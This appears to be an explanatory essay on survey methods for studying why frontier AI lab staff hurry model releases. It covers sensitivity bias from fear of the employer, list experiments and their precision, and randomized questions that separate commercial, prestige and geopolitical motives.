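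This study doesn't show how AI researchers would respond. Most of them already know the arguments, so a short article might not affect them. They might also trust Musk more or less than the public does. But surveyors could use the design with researchers after fixing two problems. First, both warnings mentioned war and only one had a clear effect, so the speaker may have mattered more than the argument. A new version could leave out the speakers or assign them at random. Second, even the comparison group read that an arms race was beginning, so a new version could add a group that reads nothing about one.

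### Fear of the employer

People also give inaccurate answers when the truth is embarrassing or risky. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that this happens only when the respondent has a person or group in mind, thinks that person or group could find out the answer and would prefer a particular one, and expects bad consequences for giving a different one. The person or group can be the interviewer, a government, an employer or the respondent herself.

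All four conditions could easily apply to Nadia. If a survey asks whether her lab releases models too quickly, she may think of her manager, wonder whether the company could identify her from her job title and team, guess what the company would like to hear, and remember that much of her pay is in shares. A promise of anonymity addresses only her worry about being identified, and only if she believes it.

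A lab employee who tells surveyors that her team shortened a test could break a confidentiality agreement, even if nobody at the company objects to her opinion. Surveyors can reduce this risk by asking what employees think labs should do and leaving out questions about particular products, but they would then learn less about what happens inside labs.

How surveyors find respondents can also affect the answers. Only the companies have complete lists of their technical staff. If a lab sends the invitations, the sampling frame is nearly perfect, but every respondent will answer with their employer in mind. An outside surveyor who finds people on LinkedIn will miss some of them but may get franker answers from the rest.

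The safe answer can also differ between labs. If Nadia's chief executive often says that democracies must win, she may exaggerate her fear of China. At a lab where most of her colleagues had signed a letter against military contracts, she might hide that fear. In a survey of both labs, these errors could leave the overall average fairly accurate but distort the measured difference between the labs.

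### List experiments

In a list experiment, respondents don't have to reveal their answer to a sensitive question. The surveyor randomly divides them into two groups. Members of the first group read four harmless statements, such as "I speak more than one language at home", and report only how many are true. Members of the second group read the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would look for another job if my shares became worthless", and also report only the number.

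Because the groups are randomly assigned, their members should agree with about the same number of harmless statements on average. If the first group's mean is 1.9 and the second group's is 2.3, the extra 0.4 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 40 percent of people agree with it. If Nadia answers "three", nobody can tell whether the statement about shares is one of the three she agrees with.

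Blair and colleagues describe a list experiment on vote buying in Kenya. The list and a direct question gave similar figures for how many people had received money from a party or politician, but the list gave a clearly higher figure for how many people's votes the money had influenced. Lab staff might be similar, in that hardly anyone would mind saying they own shares, but some might not want to say that the shares influence their work.

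The method is much less precise than a direct question. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1, so the 95 percent interval around an estimate of 40 percent runs from about 20 to 60 percent. Asking the same 400 people directly would give an interval of about 35 to 45 percent, if they told the truth.

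So a list experiment is worth using only if people would otherwise misreport a lot. With these numbers, a direct question would have to be off by about 10 points before the list was likely to be more accurate. Blair and colleagues compared thirty years of list experiments with direct questions and found that the bias was typically smaller than that. But they also found that people exaggerate their support for authoritarian governments, which, like employers, can punish someone for a wrong answer. For lab staff, a list experiment therefore makes sense for one or two questions about the employer, but direct questions are probably better for most others.

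A double list can reduce the uncertainty. Everyone answers two lists of different harmless statements. Half the people see the sensitive statement in the first list, and the rest see it in the second. This roughly halves the variance and narrows the interval in the example to about 26 to 54 percent.

The list should include a harmless statement that is true of few people. If all four harmless statements are true of Nadia and she answers "five", she has revealed her answer about the shares. Respondents must also count honestly, and the sensitive statement mustn't change how they answer the others.

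Even a good list experiment can't show much about who holds a view. Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, developed better methods than comparing the two means, but small samples remain a problem. Blair and colleagues calculate that, with 2,000 respondents, a standard list experiment can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it exceeds 20 points. That rules out most comparisons between labs. The method also can't detect motives that people hide from themselves, because they will leave those out of their counts too.

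### Questions that separate the motives

Asking lab staff to choose their "main reason" would mostly collect the reasons they like to give. A better survey would vary one motive at a time and measure how the answers change. The questions below are for technical staff at American labs, and a Chinese version would swap the countries.

| Question | What varies at random | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
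| How many weeks should your lab spend on safety tests of its next major model before releasing it? | One added assumption, or none | Which motives are hurrying people |
| Which of these two jobs would you take? | Cash pay, how often the lab is first to major results, and whether its work helps your country's lead in AI | How much pay people would give up for prestige or national advantage |
| Divide 100 points among your reasons for staying in your job. | The order of the reasons | Stated motives, including curiosity, colleagues and making AI safer |
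| What reasons did you hear for your last deadline? | Nothing | How pressure from rivals, investors or customers reaches staff |
| Of every 100 technical staff at other frontier labs, how many would accept a two-month delay if every lab delayed? | Nothing | Second-order beliefs |

The first question does most of the work. One group would answer it without any added assumption, and each of the others would read one of these:

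- *Geopolitical motive:* inspectors have confirmed that every leading Chinese lab has stopped training new models for a year.
- *Commercial motive:* a later release won't affect your lab's revenue or the value of your shares.
- *Prestige motive:* your team will get the same public credit even if another lab releases first.
- *Race pressure as a whole:* every other frontier lab will test its next model for as long as yours does.

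Suppose 1,000 staff answer, 200 in each group, and their answers have a standard deviation of 4 weeks. The margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 0.8 weeks. Suppose also that the first group averages 3 weeks, the China group 3.3, the commercial group 5.1, the credit group 3.6 and the last group 6.8. The commercial motive is clearly making people hurry, while the differences for the China and credit groups could be due to chance. The effects needn't add up to the total, because the motives overlap. For example, a rival's early launch can reduce both the credit a team gets and the value of its shares.

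The question about jobs turns Stern's comparison of job offers into an experiment. A respondent might choose between $400,000 at a lab that is usually first to major results and $450,000 at one that is usually second. If about half choose the first lab, the typical respondent values being first at about $50,000 a year. The pay has to be in cash because shares in the leading lab would combine money with prestige. The answers are still stated preferences, and people may be more willing to give up hypothetical pay than real pay.

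Respondents who divide 100 points among their reasons have to choose between them, which they don't have to do when they rate each reason separately. The list needs to include reasons unrelated to the race, or the race motives will look stronger than they are. The surveyor could also check for framing effects by asking half the staff about finishing the tests and the other half about delaying the release. If the results differ much, the surveyor should publish both.

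No survey has reached anything like 1,000 frontier lab staff. With 100, the surveyor could ask everyone the first question without an assumption, then again with one of the four assumptions, so that 25 people consider each. If the changes in people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 weeks, the margin of error is again about 0.8 weeks. But respondents can see what the surveyor is testing, and someone who doesn't want to look greedy can give the same number twice.
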